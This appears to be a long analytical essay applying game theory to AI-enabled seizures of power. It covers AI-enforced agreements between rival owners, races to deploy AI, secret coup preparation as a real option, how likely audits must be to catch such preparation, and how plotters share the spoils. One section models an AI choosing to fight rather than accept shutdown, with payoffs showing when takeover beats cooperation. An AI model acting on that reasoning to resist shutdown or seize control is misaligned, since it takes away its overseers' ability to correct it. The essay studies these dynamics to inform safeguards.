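Fearon compares states to two gunslingers who would both prefer peace to fighting, but need an effective sheriff before either can trust the other. A sufficiently capable AI might fill that role for agreements that no court could enforce. The two sides could own it jointly, give it control over the important systems, and instruct it to deliver each side's share even if the balance of power between them shifted. In the worked example, the leader could then believe a promise of 0.3, and neither side would need to fight.

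In *Servant of Many Masters*, the computer scientists Critch and Russell (2017) asked how a jointly owned AI should divide things between owners who disagree about the facts. In their example, Alice and Bob are about to receive a cake, and each values half of it at 20 and all of it at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If a robot splits the cake evenly, each gets 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second arrangement, although neither cares what colour the cake is.

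Their theorem generalises this. To leave no improvement that both owners would welcome, the AI should judge each owner's interests by that owner's own beliefs. It should also keep multiplying the weight it gives each owner by the probability that owner had assigned to what the AI then observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice's wishes afterwards count nine times as much as Bob's.

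This could help with a disagreement that would otherwise block a deal. A founder who expects AI progress to be very fast and an official who expects it to be slow might both prefer a contract that gives more to whoever turns out to be right. Critch and Russell hope such arrangements will make joint ownership more attractive to countries than racing to build separate systems.

But the theorem assumes that the owners know each other's beliefs and still disagree. A leader with secret capabilities breaks that assumption, since nobody should bet against someone who already knows the outcome. The arrangement also makes the commitment problem worse. If Alice won ten such bets in a row, her weight would be about 3.5 billion times Bob's, and Bob would have a strong reason to break the contract. Critch and Russell add the condition that the owners must remain willing to uphold the contract after the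 AI has settled their bets. If either side can still overpower the AI, the arrangement only postpones the fight.

AI systems can also make promises credible by letting each other read their code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) reviews research on programs that do this before acting. Such programs can cooperate even if they meet only once, because each can make its cooperation depend on what the other's code will do. Early versions were brittle and required the code to match exactly. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by cheating whatever the other does. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) explains that an unconditional promise to cooperate in this situation only invites exploitation, but a promise to cooperate if the other side does can make cooperation worthwhile for both.

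Better commitments would also make threats more credible, which is why *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* treats the ability to make them as "dual-use". A leader could program an AI to fight unless the government conceded 0.39, almost the top of the bargaining range. If the government had already bound itself to fight unless it kept at least 0.79, the two demands would add up to 1.18, more than the whole prize, and both sides would be committed to a war that neither wanted.

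Guarding a deal also takes resources. In a 1953 letter, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or into "some form of dictatorial government". Powell uses the letter to show that a side may attack because peace has become too expensive to defend. In the worked example, if keeping the peace used up more than a fifth of the prize, the sides would have less to divide than they could expect from fighting. AI guards might be much cheaper than the nuclear forces Eisenhower had in mind, but they would have to last as long as the deal.

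Anyone who expects a seizure to bring permanent control already assumes that AI can preserve a set of instructions for a very long time, so they can't consistently reject a deal by claiming that no AI could preserve an agreed division of control for just as long. A deal is harder to arrange, though, because both parties must be able to check that the AI doesn't secretly favor the other, whereas a dictator only needs to trust it himself. The parties also have to finish checking and hand over control while each still needs the other's consent, because a leader who already has a decisive strategic advantage has little reason to submit to an AI that enforces a deal.

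## Does fear of a rival make it rational to move first?

A comfortable life, or a fair share of the future, is worth less to a leader who thinks someone else is about to take everything. Suppose staying put is worth 1, ruling alone is worth 1.1 and a failed attempt is worth 0. The break-even probability of success is then 1/1.1, or about 91%. Now add a 50% chance that a rival will seize control and leave the leader with nothing. The expected value of staying put falls to 0.5, and the break-even probability falls to 0.5/1.1, or about 45%, even though the leader values ruling no more than before.

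In general, let r be the chance that a rival takes over if the leader does nothing, and let U be the value of the leader's life under that rival. An attempt beats staying put when

p > ((1 − r)S + rU − F) / (W − F)

| Chance of a rival's takeover | Break-even if the rival leaves the leader nothing | Break-even if the leader keeps 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91% | 91% |
| 10% | 82% | 89% |
| 50% | 45% | 82% |
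| 90% | 9% | 75% |

If a leader expects to stay rich and free under a rival, even a near-certain takeover by that rival does little to justify trying to seize power first. Fear of a rival is a strong motive only for someone who expects the rival's victory to ruin them or people they care about.

Fear of a rival also matters most for people with modest ambitions. If someone values ruling a million times as much as the status quo, a 50% chance of a ruinous takeover by a rival lowers the chance of success they need from one in a million to one in two million, but they would already be willing to act at almost any odds.

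### When each side fears the other

The rival may also be considering whether to move first out of fear. The economist Thomas Schelling analysed this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), in a chapter on the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In his example, a homeowner with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think that the homeowner is about to shoot, or that the homeowner expects him to shoot, and either belief gives him a reason to shoot first. Schelling asked whether a temptation to strike first that was too weak to cause an attack on its own could grow as each side guessed at the other's expectations, until both attacked.

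Suppose two company heads each value ruling at 1.1, and each would have a 0.6 probability of succeeding in an attempt to seize power. If both try, chance decides who goes first, and the other gets a turn only if the first attempt fails. The table gives one head's expected utility.

| | Rival holds back | Rival makes an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Leader holds back | 1 | 0.4 |
| Leader makes an attempt | 0.66 | 0.46 |

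The leader does better by doing whatever the rival does, whether that is holding back or trying to seize power. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, one peaceful and one violent, and both leaders prefer the peaceful one. With these numbers, a leader should hold back unless the rival is more than about 85% likely to act. If ruling were worth 1.5 instead of 1.1, that threshold would be about 30%.

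Peace is harder to keep when nobody knows how nervous the others are. Imagine that company heads fall into five equal groups. The first group would attempt a seizure whatever anyone else did. The other four would do so only if they thought the chance of a rival's attempt was above 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% respectively. The first group makes the chance 20%, so the group with the 10% threshold acts too. That raises the chance to 40%, which leads the group with the 30% threshold to act, and so on until everyone does. If the 30% threshold had been 45%, the process would have stopped at 40%, and the remaining 60% of company heads would have stayed peaceful.

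*The Manhattan Trap* calls this kind of game a trust dilemma and argues that it describes a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence. In its example, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back unless it is at least 89% sure that the other will race. Reassuring each country that the other will hold back can therefore be enough to prevent a race, which is not true in a prisoner's dilemma.

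### An AI and the people who might switch it off

Saklakov's model of an AI deciding whether to seize control also includes the humans' decision. They choose between trusting the AI and shutting it down first, while the AI chooses between cooperating and fighting. The model assumes that both sides are rational and that each knows the other's incentives. Its main result is that peace can be stable only if the AI would be worse off if it fought. If the AI would gain or break even, the humans expect a betrayal and try to shut it down, and the AI has no reason to wait for them. Saklakov supports this with an informal argument, not a full proof.

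The model keeps the risk of shutdown fixed, although Saklakov notes that an AI expecting an attack would have more reason to fight. The formulas show how large this effect could be. Suppose an AI has a discount factor of 0.9 and would lose three periods' reward in a takeover. If humans have a 1% chance of shutting it down in each period, cooperating is worth about 9.2 and fighting is worth 6, so the AI cooperates. If nervous operators raise the chance to 10%, cooperating is worth only about 5.3, and the AI fights. It switches from cooperating to fighting at a risk of about 7.4%. People who wrongly fear the AI could therefore give it a reason to fight by becoming more likely to shut it down.

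The same spiral could occur between a founder and a government, and the founder's good intentions would not prevent it if the government had no way of seeing them. But the claim that conflict is inevitable depends on assumptions that fit people badly. Unlike the AI's takeover, a human attempt can fail, so a founder who would enjoy ruling may still lose on average by trying. Governments also can't read founders' incentives. A government that suspected one founder in a hundred of wanting to seize power could not sensibly remove all hundred. It also has many options between trust and a pre-emptive strike, such as inspections and new rules.

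Saklakov suggests that human factions could face a similar problem with each other. A group that feared another's use of AI might try to capture the system or build its own, and a single actor with something to gain from seizing power might destabilise everyone else. Saklakov offers this as a conjecture, but simple arithmetic gives it some support. If each of five company heads independently had a 10% chance of being someone who would attempt a seizure, there would be a 41% chance that at least one of them would.

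### Racing towards an expected loss

Financial theory usually advises investors to delay an irreversible decision when the outcome is very uncertain. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, tries to explain why the United States and China seem to be doing the opposite with AI. Two risk-neutral players decide when to deploy a very powerful system. The prize, V, changes randomly over time. The system is safe with probability a, which rises with the time spent on safety research. Otherwise, it causes a disaster that costs each player D, whichever of them deployed it. Deployment costs I, and whoever comes second gets a share s of the prize. The expected payoffs are

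First: (1 − s)aV − (1 − a)D − I

Second: saV − (1 − a)D

The expected loss from disaster appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Being first is better whenever V is greater than I / ((1 − 2s)a), no matter how bad the disaster would be.

Suppose the prize is worth 10 and the system is 80% likely to be safe. Deploying subtracts 1 from a player's payoff, a disaster subtracts 100 from both players' payoffs, and the loser gets no share of the prize. Deploying first has an expected value of 8 − 20 − 1 = −13, while coming second has an expected value of −20. Each player would rather be first, even though both would do better if nobody deployed. Making the disaster ten times worse changes the payoffs to −193 and −200, but the advantage of being first is still 7. With the original disaster loss of 100, deploying first is better than coming second once the prize exceeds 1.25,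 but it has a positive expected value only when the prize exceeds 26.25. Tan calls the range between those values the suicide region.

A player who was sure the rival would never deploy would wait in this region, because 0 is better than −13. But both players expect that the prize may eventually be worth the risk, so each has a reason to move slightly before the other, which gives the other a reason to move earlier still. Tan concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work unless something changes the payoffs, such as making whoever deploys first personally liable for the damage.

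Sharing the prize could also remove the pressure to move first, since nobody needs to hurry if the loser gets half. In the worked example, the suicide region disappears only if the loser's share is at least about 49%.

A player who believes the rival is careless has another motive, which Tan calls the saviour premium. If the player's own system is 80% likely to be safe and the rival's only 70%, being first reduces the expected harm by a tenth of D, the harm a disaster would do. This adds 10 to the advantage of being first when D is 100, and 100 when D is 1,000. The people most afraid of a catastrophe may therefore be in the greatest hurry. A smaller accident that convinced everyone of the danger could speed up the race, because each side would be more anxious to keep the technology from the other. Tan sees this reasoning in public statements by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the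 head of OpenAI.

Tan models states deploying a technology, not individuals seizing power. The cancellation still applies to a founder who thinks someone will soon build dangerous AI anyway, but it does not apply to the risk of prison, because only the person who attempts a coup faces that risk. The assumption that the loser gets almost nothing is also doubtful for company heads, because the founder of the second-best AI company might be very rich if the winner had won only a commercial race.

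### What OpenAI's founders feared

The people who created OpenAI had fears like these long before anyone had very powerful AI. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a May 2015 email in which Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it might be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes Musk as saying in 2016 that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

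Soon the founders feared each other as well. In September 2017 they were negotiating over a new for-profit company, and Musk wanted initial control of it. In an email that OpenAI (2024) later published, two of his co-founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, told him that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", meaning AI with roughly human-level general ability. They reminded him of his worry that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". They shared that worry, and for the same reason they opposed a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose to.

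Musk had said he did not want to control the final AGI, and a week earlier he had written that his initial control would "change quickly". Sutskever and Brockman doubted he would give it up once the technology was close. They also told Altman they had not been able to fully trust his judgement. Nine minutes later, Musk replied that the discussions were over. He left OpenAI the following February and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. OpenAI had begun partly as an effort to stop Google from winning, but that effort ended with more companies in the race.

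ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* confirms that the 2017 emails became public through the court case. OpenAI had an interest in choosing messages that made Musk look bad. But the founders wrote them years before the lawsuit, so they are better evidence than later public statements. The emails show that people at the centre of the industry took the danger of a rival's dictatorship seriously, but not that anyone considered an illegal seizure. The founders responded by starting a company, arguing over board seats and leaving. In January 2018, Brockman wrote to Musk that they should not be willing to destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race".

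The lawsuit did not settle whose fears were justified. In May 2026, a nine-member advisory jury unanimously decided in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late, and according to Michigan Public (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and threw out the case. The verdict form reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) shows that the jurors answered only questions about the time limit and did not rule on the allegations. Musk said he would appeal. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the judge suggested an appeal might be difficult, because the date by which he should have sued was a question of fact for the jury.

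### Deterrence between states

Nuclear deterrence gives a country a reason to wait, because it can expect to survive as long as its enemy believes that an attack would bring retaliation. In Tan's comparison with a nuclear standoff, a more destructive war makes striking first less attractive, because a country can avoid the war by waiting. In the AI race, however, waiting does not protect a country from a rival's disaster.

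*The Manhattan Trap* argues that superintelligent AI could also weaken nuclear deterrence by letting one country disable another's weapons. A country that expected to lose its deterrent might attack its rival's data centres or chip factories first. The leading country would avoid this danger only if its rival did not understand what was at stake, did not know how far the project had got, or believed it could still win. But a project that large would be hard to keep secret, and if the rival expected to win, the race would be dangerously close.

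The same work gives an example of how a country concerned only with its own survival might reason. In it, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. The United States therefore builds, accepting a 10% risk to humanity's survival. The calculation treats the 20% as fixed, but American restraint could lower that chance if China is building mainly out of fear of the United States.

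In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) are less sure that a race would lead to a preventive war. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not destroy the rival's programme. It is also hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. The danger would grow if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They see little sign so far that China is set on racing to superintelligence, which makes an American race look more like a way of creating the threat than a response to it.

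The main deterrent to a coup by a company head is a government that would survive the attempt and punish whoever made it. Company heads have no nuclear weapons with which to deter each other.

### Reasons to hold back

The rival-adjusted formula compares seizing power with doing nothing, but a company head who fears a rival has other choices. They could warn the government, the rival's board or the public. If a warning cut the chance of a ruinous takeover from 50% to 10%, not seizing power would be worth 0.9 and the break-even probability would rise from 45% to 82%. States have no higher authority to call on, so the case for moving first is weaker for a company head than for a country, at least when the government is not the feared rival.

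A founder also has to be very sure of a rival's intentions before fear can justify an attempt that is unlikely to succeed. With a 5% chance of success and ruling worth 1.1, an attempt makes sense only if the chance of a ruinous takeover is above about 94%. Tom Davidson's guess of a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup over thirty years is far lower, and it includes coups that might leave other company heads comfortable. Fear mostly matters when the founder's own chances are good, and few people can have good chances at once.

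Moving first can also provoke the attack that the leader feared. Suppose a rival is 10% likely to take over, but would be 50% likely to do so after noticing the leader's preparations. Even if the leader prepared only as a precaution, being noticed would cut the value of staying put from 0.9 to 0.5. That loss of 0.4 is four times what even certain success would add to the value of a safe life under the existing order. Secret preparations might avoid the reaction, but if discovered, they would look like proof of bad intentions.

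Leaders can try to show that they are not a threat. Patell and Guest consider how the United States could reassure its rivals, and much of their reasoning applies to companies. Spending a lot of money to show good faith does not work, because an aggressive state would gain even more from being trusted and would gladly spend as much. A deposit that the state would lose by breaking its promise is more useful. For a leader who values ruling at 1.1, losing a deposit worth more than 0.1 would make even a guaranteed seizure unattractive. A deposit that size would not stop a leader who valued ruling at a million, and a rival may not know which kind of leader it faces.

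A stronger kind of reassurance removes the ability to attack, whatever the leader wants. Patell and Guest suggest building AI systems that lack dangerous abilities or refuse to use them even when their operator asks. A company could likewise train its AI to refuse to help anyone, including its own chief executive, take over a state. But developers can't yet make such refusals reliable. Outsiders would also have to be confident that the company had no hidden system without the restriction, and that its AI wouldn't help build a successor without it.

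Even imperfect reassurance can work. In the game between two company heads, each holds back as long as the other seems less than 85% likely to act, so an inspection that lowered that estimate from 90% to 60% would be enough. The timing of reassurance matters more than its completeness. Tan argues that reliable monitoring calms a race while both sides are far from the finish, because each can see that it has time to be careful. Near the end, the same monitoring could show the trailing side that it is about to lose and lead it to deploy an unsafe system while it still can.

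## Why might secret preparation look rational when an attempt does not?

A leader who has good reason not to seize power today might still prepare in case a better chance comes along. Suppose staying put is worth 1, ruling is worth 10 and a failed attempt is worth 0. An attempt with a 5% chance of success is worth only 0.5, so the leader should hold back. But if the odds improve later, a leader who hasn't prepared may miss the chance. Preparation can mean anything that makes a later attempt more feasible, because the reasoning depends only on the resources it takes and how likely other people are to notice.

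### Paying for the right to choose later

An option is the right, but not the duty, to do something later. The McKinsey Quarterly's *How Much Is Flexibility Worth?* (1998) uses the ancient example of Thales, who paid a small sum for the right to rent olive presses at a fixed price. A large harvest would make the presses worth more than that price, and if the harvest was poor, he could decline to rent them and lose only what he had paid.

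Economists call an option "real" when it concerns a project instead of shares or other financial assets. The standard book on the theory is Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty*. In *The Options Approach to Capital Investment* (1995), they object that the usual rule for investment decisions compares investing today with never investing. Managers can usually wait, and when they make an irreversible investment they give up the chance to learn something first. The break-even probability for seizing power also leaves out the option of waiting.

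In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) considers a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now, but next year the price will move permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $300 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, so the firm should wait.

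Greater uncertainty makes waiting more valuable. If the price moved to either $200 or $0, building now would still be worth $300, but waiting would be worth about $636. The firm would gain more if the price rose and lose nothing extra if it fell, because it wouldn't build.

A leader's odds of seizing power work in the same way. If the chance of success were certain to stay at 5%, the ability to make an attempt would be worthless, because the break-even probability is 10%. If instead there is a 5% chance that an opening will raise the chance of success to 90%, and the chance of success will otherwise fall to about 0.5%, the average is still 5%. But an attempt during the opening would be worth 9, which is 8 more than staying put, and the leader can stay put if no opening appears. The ability to make an attempt is now worth 5% of 8, or 0.4.

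Uncertainty therefore makes people more willing to acquire options but less willing to use them. In the mid-1980s, oil prices fell and seemed harder to predict. According to Pindyck, oil companies paid more than ever for offshore leases, which gave them the right to drill, but spent less on development. Great uncertainty about AI could likewise lead to many preparations and few attempts, so the absence of attempts would be weak evidence that nobody was preparing.

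Waiting is worth less when somebody else may take the opportunity first. Pindyck gives the example of a market with room for only one firm. Sole control of the future is similar, because only one ruler can have it.

### How much risk of discovery is enough?

Suppose the leader must give up 0.01 in value to prepare. If nobody could discover the preparation, the leader would get something worth 0.4 in return, even though an attempt today would be a mistake.

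Now let d be the chance that someone discovers the preparation before an opening appears. Discovery costs the leader 1 unit, which is everything that staying put was worth, and ends any chance of acting later. Preparing beats not preparing when

(1 − d) × 0.4 > 0.01 + d

d < 0.39 / 1.4 ≈ 28%

So a chance of discovery above about 28% would deter the leader, and fairly modest audits could achieve that. If the preparation had to stay hidden for four years, yearly audits that each had a 10% chance of finding it would together have a 34% chance of finding it in time.

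Deterrence is much harder once an opening has appeared. An attempt then has a 90% chance of success, so the penalty for failure would have to reach 81 units to deter the leader. With a 99% chance, it would have to reach 891 units. If success were certain, no penalty for failure would deter the leader. But years earlier, when an opening is still unlikely, a penalty of 1 unit can deter the same person from preparing.

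Research on ordinary crime also suggests concentrating on detection. *Deterrence*, by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, concludes that the certainty of being caught deters more effectively than the severity of the consequences. The US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) calls it "vastly more powerful". Detection has a smaller advantage in the worked example, where the chance of discovery starts at 10% and deterring the leader would take either 2.8 times that chance or 3.5 times the penalty. The advantage arises because detection ends the opportunity as well as bringing punishment. Heads of AI companies may not respond to risk as ordinary offenders do, so the research supports concentrating on detection more than it supports any particular threshold.

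The 28% figure also depends on the other numbers in the example.

| Change to the example | Chance of discovery needed to deter preparation |
|---|---|
| No change | 28% |
| Discovery costs 5 instead of 1 | 7% |
| Preparation costs 0.2 instead of 0.01 | 14% |
| An opening has a 1% chance instead of 5% | 6% |
| Acting gains a million instead of 8 | 99.998% |

When openings are rarer, weaker audits are enough to deter preparation. But someone who values control a million times as much as ordinary life would prepare unless discovery was almost certain. Audits can still stop such people by finding their preparations, though an audit with a 30% chance of success would leave seven in ten of them waiting for an opening.

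### Is preparation really cheap and reversible?

The 0.01 loss from preparing is an assumption, and the true loss may be far higher. Even a loss that small would use up the whole 0.4 in forty months if it recurred every month. Discovery could also mean a loss of more than 1 unit if it alarmed a rival into moving first.

An option also loses much of its value if its holder can't easily give it up. Adner and Levinthal (2004) argue in *What Is Not a Real Option* that this is a common problem in business. A financial option has an expiry date and a market price, so its holder can tell when it has become worthless. A research project often has neither, and nobody can prove that it wouldn't succeed with more time, more money or different customers. Someone preparing to seize power can likewise always hope that an opening will come next year. A company can set deadlines and goals in advance and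 have its board enforce them, but a leader who prepares in secret has no board to do this.

Past spending can make it rational to continue something that was a mistake to start. Suppose preparation turns out to require spending 0.5 in total, more than the 0.4 it is worth. A leader who has already spent 0.3 should carry on, because spending another 0.2 gets something worth 0.4. Adner (2007), in *Real Options and Resource Reallocation Processes*, calls this kind of process in companies "rational escalation in the presence of sunk costs".

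Stopping may also be unsafe. If a leader who abandons the preparations still has to fear exposure, staying put might be worth only 0.6, and the break-even probability for an attempt would fall from 10% to 6%. Someone who prepared only to keep the option open could then make an attempt they would once have rejected.

The option is also worth less if the leader can't reliably recognise an opening. *Toward a behavioral theory of real options* warns that firms can suffer large losses if they ignore uncertainty about their present situation. Suppose the leader notices every real opening but, when there isn't one, has a 10% chance of seeing one anyway and making an attempt that fails. The option is then worth about 0.3 instead of 0.4, so preparing may still look worthwhile. But only about one in three apparent openings would be real, so most attempts would fail.

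Even when auditors notice something, it may have an innocent explanation. Forethought notes that some ways of misusing AI for a coup are hard to distinguish from legal activities such as lobbying, and that a pattern may become clear only over many uses. If auditors have a 50% chance of noticing preparation but can establish its purpose in only half of those cases, the effective chance of discovery is 25%, slightly too low to deter the leader in the example.

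Harsh punishment would also hurt innocent people. Suppose one leader in a hundred is preparing, and an audit flags 30% of those who are and 5% of those who aren't. Among 1,000 leaders, it would flag three who were preparing and about fifty who weren't. It would be unjust to punish all of them severely, but reasonable to look more closely and require a second person's approval for important decisions. Such measures could end a preparer's opportunity without proof of bad intentions, but they would do little to deter anyone. If discovery meant only losing the opportunity, preparation would be worthwhile unless the chance of discovery was above 97.5%.

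### Openings that nobody prepared for

Some leaders may have the option to seize power without having tried to acquire it. In Pindyck's account, firms' investment opportunities come mostly from their skills, knowledge, reputation and market position, which they may have built over years. The head of a leading AI company could likewise gain the means to seize power just by running the company successfully, in which case an audit for secret preparation would find nothing.

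Forethought thinks that many people might be opportunists, who would consider seizing power only if a clear chance arose. If so, preventing such chances could stop most attempts, even if a determined leader could remove the safeguards. This is plausible, but nobody knows what fraction of leaders are opportunists. In the AI Futures Project's fictional scenario, the chief executive prepares before deciding whether to seize power.

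Opportunists and people who prepare call for different safeguards. Audits can deter or catch people who prepare. Against opportunists, it matters more that no one person ever has enough unchecked authority to make an attempt easy. Limits on authority also help against people who prepare, because rarer openings make preparation less worthwhile.

### Why leaders might want safeguards

A leader who might one day have a chance to seize power also has to worry that someone else will get that chance. Forethought argues that even the most powerful leaders have good reason to support safeguards while they don't know who will be able to take over. Philosophers call this choosing rules from behind a veil of ignorance.

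The strength of this reason depends on what the leader wants. Suppose at most one opening will ever appear, and safeguards would prevent it whoever it favoured. The leader in the example would give up an option worth 0.4 but would no longer risk losing 1 unit to a successful rival, so they should prefer safeguards if the chance of a rival's takeover is above 40%. Nine rivals with a 5% chance each would exceed that, with a combined chance of 45%.

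A less ambitious leader has more reason to agree to safeguards. If ruling is worth 2 instead of 10, an opening with a 90% chance of success gains only 0.8, and the option is worth 0.04. A single rival with a 5% chance of taking over is enough to make safeguards worthwhile. But a leader who valued ruling at 10 and expected to keep 0.8 under a rival's rule would never support them for selfish reasons, because the leader would lose only 0.2 even if a rival were certain to take over.

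A leader could support safeguards today and try to remove them after pulling ahead. Forethought replies that some safeguards would be hard for one person to remove. A government can't change the terms of a contract with an AI company on its own, and other powerful people would resist losing their access to information or their say in decisions. Removal is also harder to justify if the safeguard barely slows anyone's work.

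The best time to agree on safeguards is before anyone knows who is ahead. As a leader's own chance of an opening rises, the option becomes more valuable and a rival's highest possible chance of winning falls. In the example, once the leader's chance passes about 11%, safeguards aren't worthwhile for that leader, however large the risk from rivals.

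## How does sharing the prize with co-conspirators change the sum?

A founder who can't seize power alone has to offer helpers something, usually a share of the prize. Each helper then faces a decision much like the founder's, except that the prize is smaller and may never arrive. Let V be the value of the promised share to the helper, and let c be the chance that the helper really gets it after a success. Suppose that a helper whom the leader cheats ends up no better off than after a failed attempt. Joining beats staying out when

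pcV + (1 − pc)F > S

p > (S − F) / (c(V − F))

Suppose ten equal partners trust each other completely, so c is 1. As before, the future holds 10³⁰ units of resources, staying out brings 10²⁰, and failure leaves one unit. Each partner's share is 10²⁹ units. If value is linear, the break-even probability is about 1 in 10⁹, ten times the figure for someone acting alone. If value is logarithmic, it is 20/29, or 69%, compared with 67% alone.

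A small share of the prize would satisfy people with satiable preferences, because a tenth of the future is worth nearly as much to them as all of it. But they have little reason to join, because they already get most of what they want by staying out.

### How large a group?

The political scientist William Riker argued in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962) that people form coalitions just large enough to win, because an extra member would take a share without making victory more likely. Damiani (2026) explains in *Looking for "a genuine science of Politics"* that Riker's principle assumes that one side's gain is the other's loss, that members can pay each other, and that everyone is rational and has perfect information.

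Plotters' information is far from perfect. Riker expected real groups to grow as large as their members believe they need to be, so a nervous group might recruit more people than it needs. Damiani adds that Riker offered only fragments of evidence, mostly from American history.

Suppose nine equal partners have a 45% chance of success. With linear preferences, they should admit a tenth only if that raises the chance above 50%, because each gives up a tenth of their share. With logarithmic preferences, an increase to 45.1% is enough.

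A leader doesn't have to offer equal shares. If success is 80% likely and the leader is certain to deliver the promised share, someone with linear preferences would join for slightly more than 1.25 × 10²⁰ units, about one part in eight billion of the future. Someone with logarithmic preferences would need 10²⁵ units, still only one part in 100,000. But if success were only 50% likely, the person with logarithmic preferences would need 10⁴⁰ units, more than exists.

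The size of the group also affects how it would rule. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) sets out selectorate theory. The selectorate is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the smallest number of them whose support the leader needs. In the paper's example, a leader has $1,000 to spend and could use it all on a public good worth $20 to everyone in the country. If the leader needs ten supporters, each would rather have $100 in cash. If the leader needs a hundred, each could get only $10 and would prefer the public good. The two options are equal at fifty supporters, when each would get $20 in cash. A ruler who depended on ten accomplices would therefore have little reason to provide for anyone else.

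The prospect of being left out can push people into joining. Suppose that everyone outside the group would keep only 10¹⁰ units after a successful seizure, and that one more member would not affect the odds. For someone with logarithmic preferences, joining then becomes worthwhile at a 51% chance of success instead of 69%. In the 2025 AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes Naunihal Singh's research on military coups, which found that soldiers mainly want to be on the winning side. A regime that everyone dislikes can survive because each person expects the others to defend it. The same expectation can keep a plot from attracting its first few members.

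### Will the leader pay?

According to selectorate theory, supporters have reason to doubt a challenger's promises, because a new leader can choose a coalition from the whole selectorate and will prefer people the leader likes. If the leader needs ten people and can choose from a thousand, someone who helped win power has a 1% chance of being chosen. The table shows how doubts about the promises affect a member of the group of ten.

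| Chance of receiving the promised share | Break-even if value is linear | Break-even if value is logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 1 billion | 69% |
| 90% | 1 in 900 million | 77% |
| 70% | 1 in 700 million | 99% |
| 1% | 1 in 10 million | Never worthwhile |

A moderate chance of being cheated is enough to keep out someone with logarithmic preferences, but hardly matters to someone with linear ones.

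*Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, 2026) extends the theory to leaders who learn only gradually which supporters they like and trust. The leader reassures each supporter until replacing them, so supporters can't tell who is safe. Of the 21 ministers Fidel Castro appointed in 1959, two were gone by the end of the year and he replaced four more in 1960. Several of his closest associates in the revolution were executed. About a year after consolidating his rule, Kim Jong-Un ousted the uncle who had helped bring him to power.

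Losing a share of the long-term future is usually more serious than losing a cabinet post, and an ally has to keep that share for much longer. If a ruler had a 1% chance each year of dropping any given ally, that ally would have a 37% chance of lasting a century and a 0.004% chance of lasting a thousand years. In the model by Melnick and colleagues, the risk falls over time, because supporters who have survived many rounds of replacement are probably people the leader likes.

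In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008), the economist Roger Myerson studies what could make a leader's promises believable. He imagines a ruler who collects a fixed income and occasionally faces a challenger. The ruler needs captains to win each battle but can govern without them in between. If cheating the captains had no consequences, the ruler would never pay them, and they would foresee this and refuse to fight.

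Now suppose the captains meet regularly, and all withdraw their support if the ruler cheats any of them. A ruler who cheats keeps the whole income until the next challenger arrives, and then loses power. A ruler who pays keeps less but has a chance p of surviving each challenge. If challenges arrive at an average rate of λ a year and the ruler discounts the future at a rate of δ, paying is better only if

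share of income paid to captains ≤ pλ / (δ + λ)

With even odds in each battle and a 5% discount rate, a ruler who expects a challenge every five years would pay up to 40% of the income, while one who expects a challenge every thousand years would pay about 1%, so a safer ruler is less trustworthy. Patience partly offsets this, since at a discount rate of 0.01% the ruler who expects a challenge every thousand years would pay up to 45%. Anyone who wants power for the sake of the distant future has to be about that patient.

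A ruler can credibly promise captains more by giving them the power to remove a ruler who cheats. In Myerson's example, each competing leader who accepts this check recruits thirty captains and pays them a total of 83% of the leader's income. A leader who refuses the check can't recruit anybody against a rival with thirty captains. Leaders therefore have a selfish reason to limit their own power while they still need help.

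Whether they keep to the limits later is less certain. In *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, Svolik (2009) models a dictator who can gradually take power from his allies, while they try to deter him by threatening a coup. The threat restrains him in a contested dictatorship, but in an established one he has grown too strong for it to work. Boix and Svolik (2009) argue that governing councils help rulers and allies share power because regular meetings make it harder for them to hide their actions from each other. But the councils work only while the allies could credibly rebel, and rulers abandon them when the balance of power shifts far enough in their favor.

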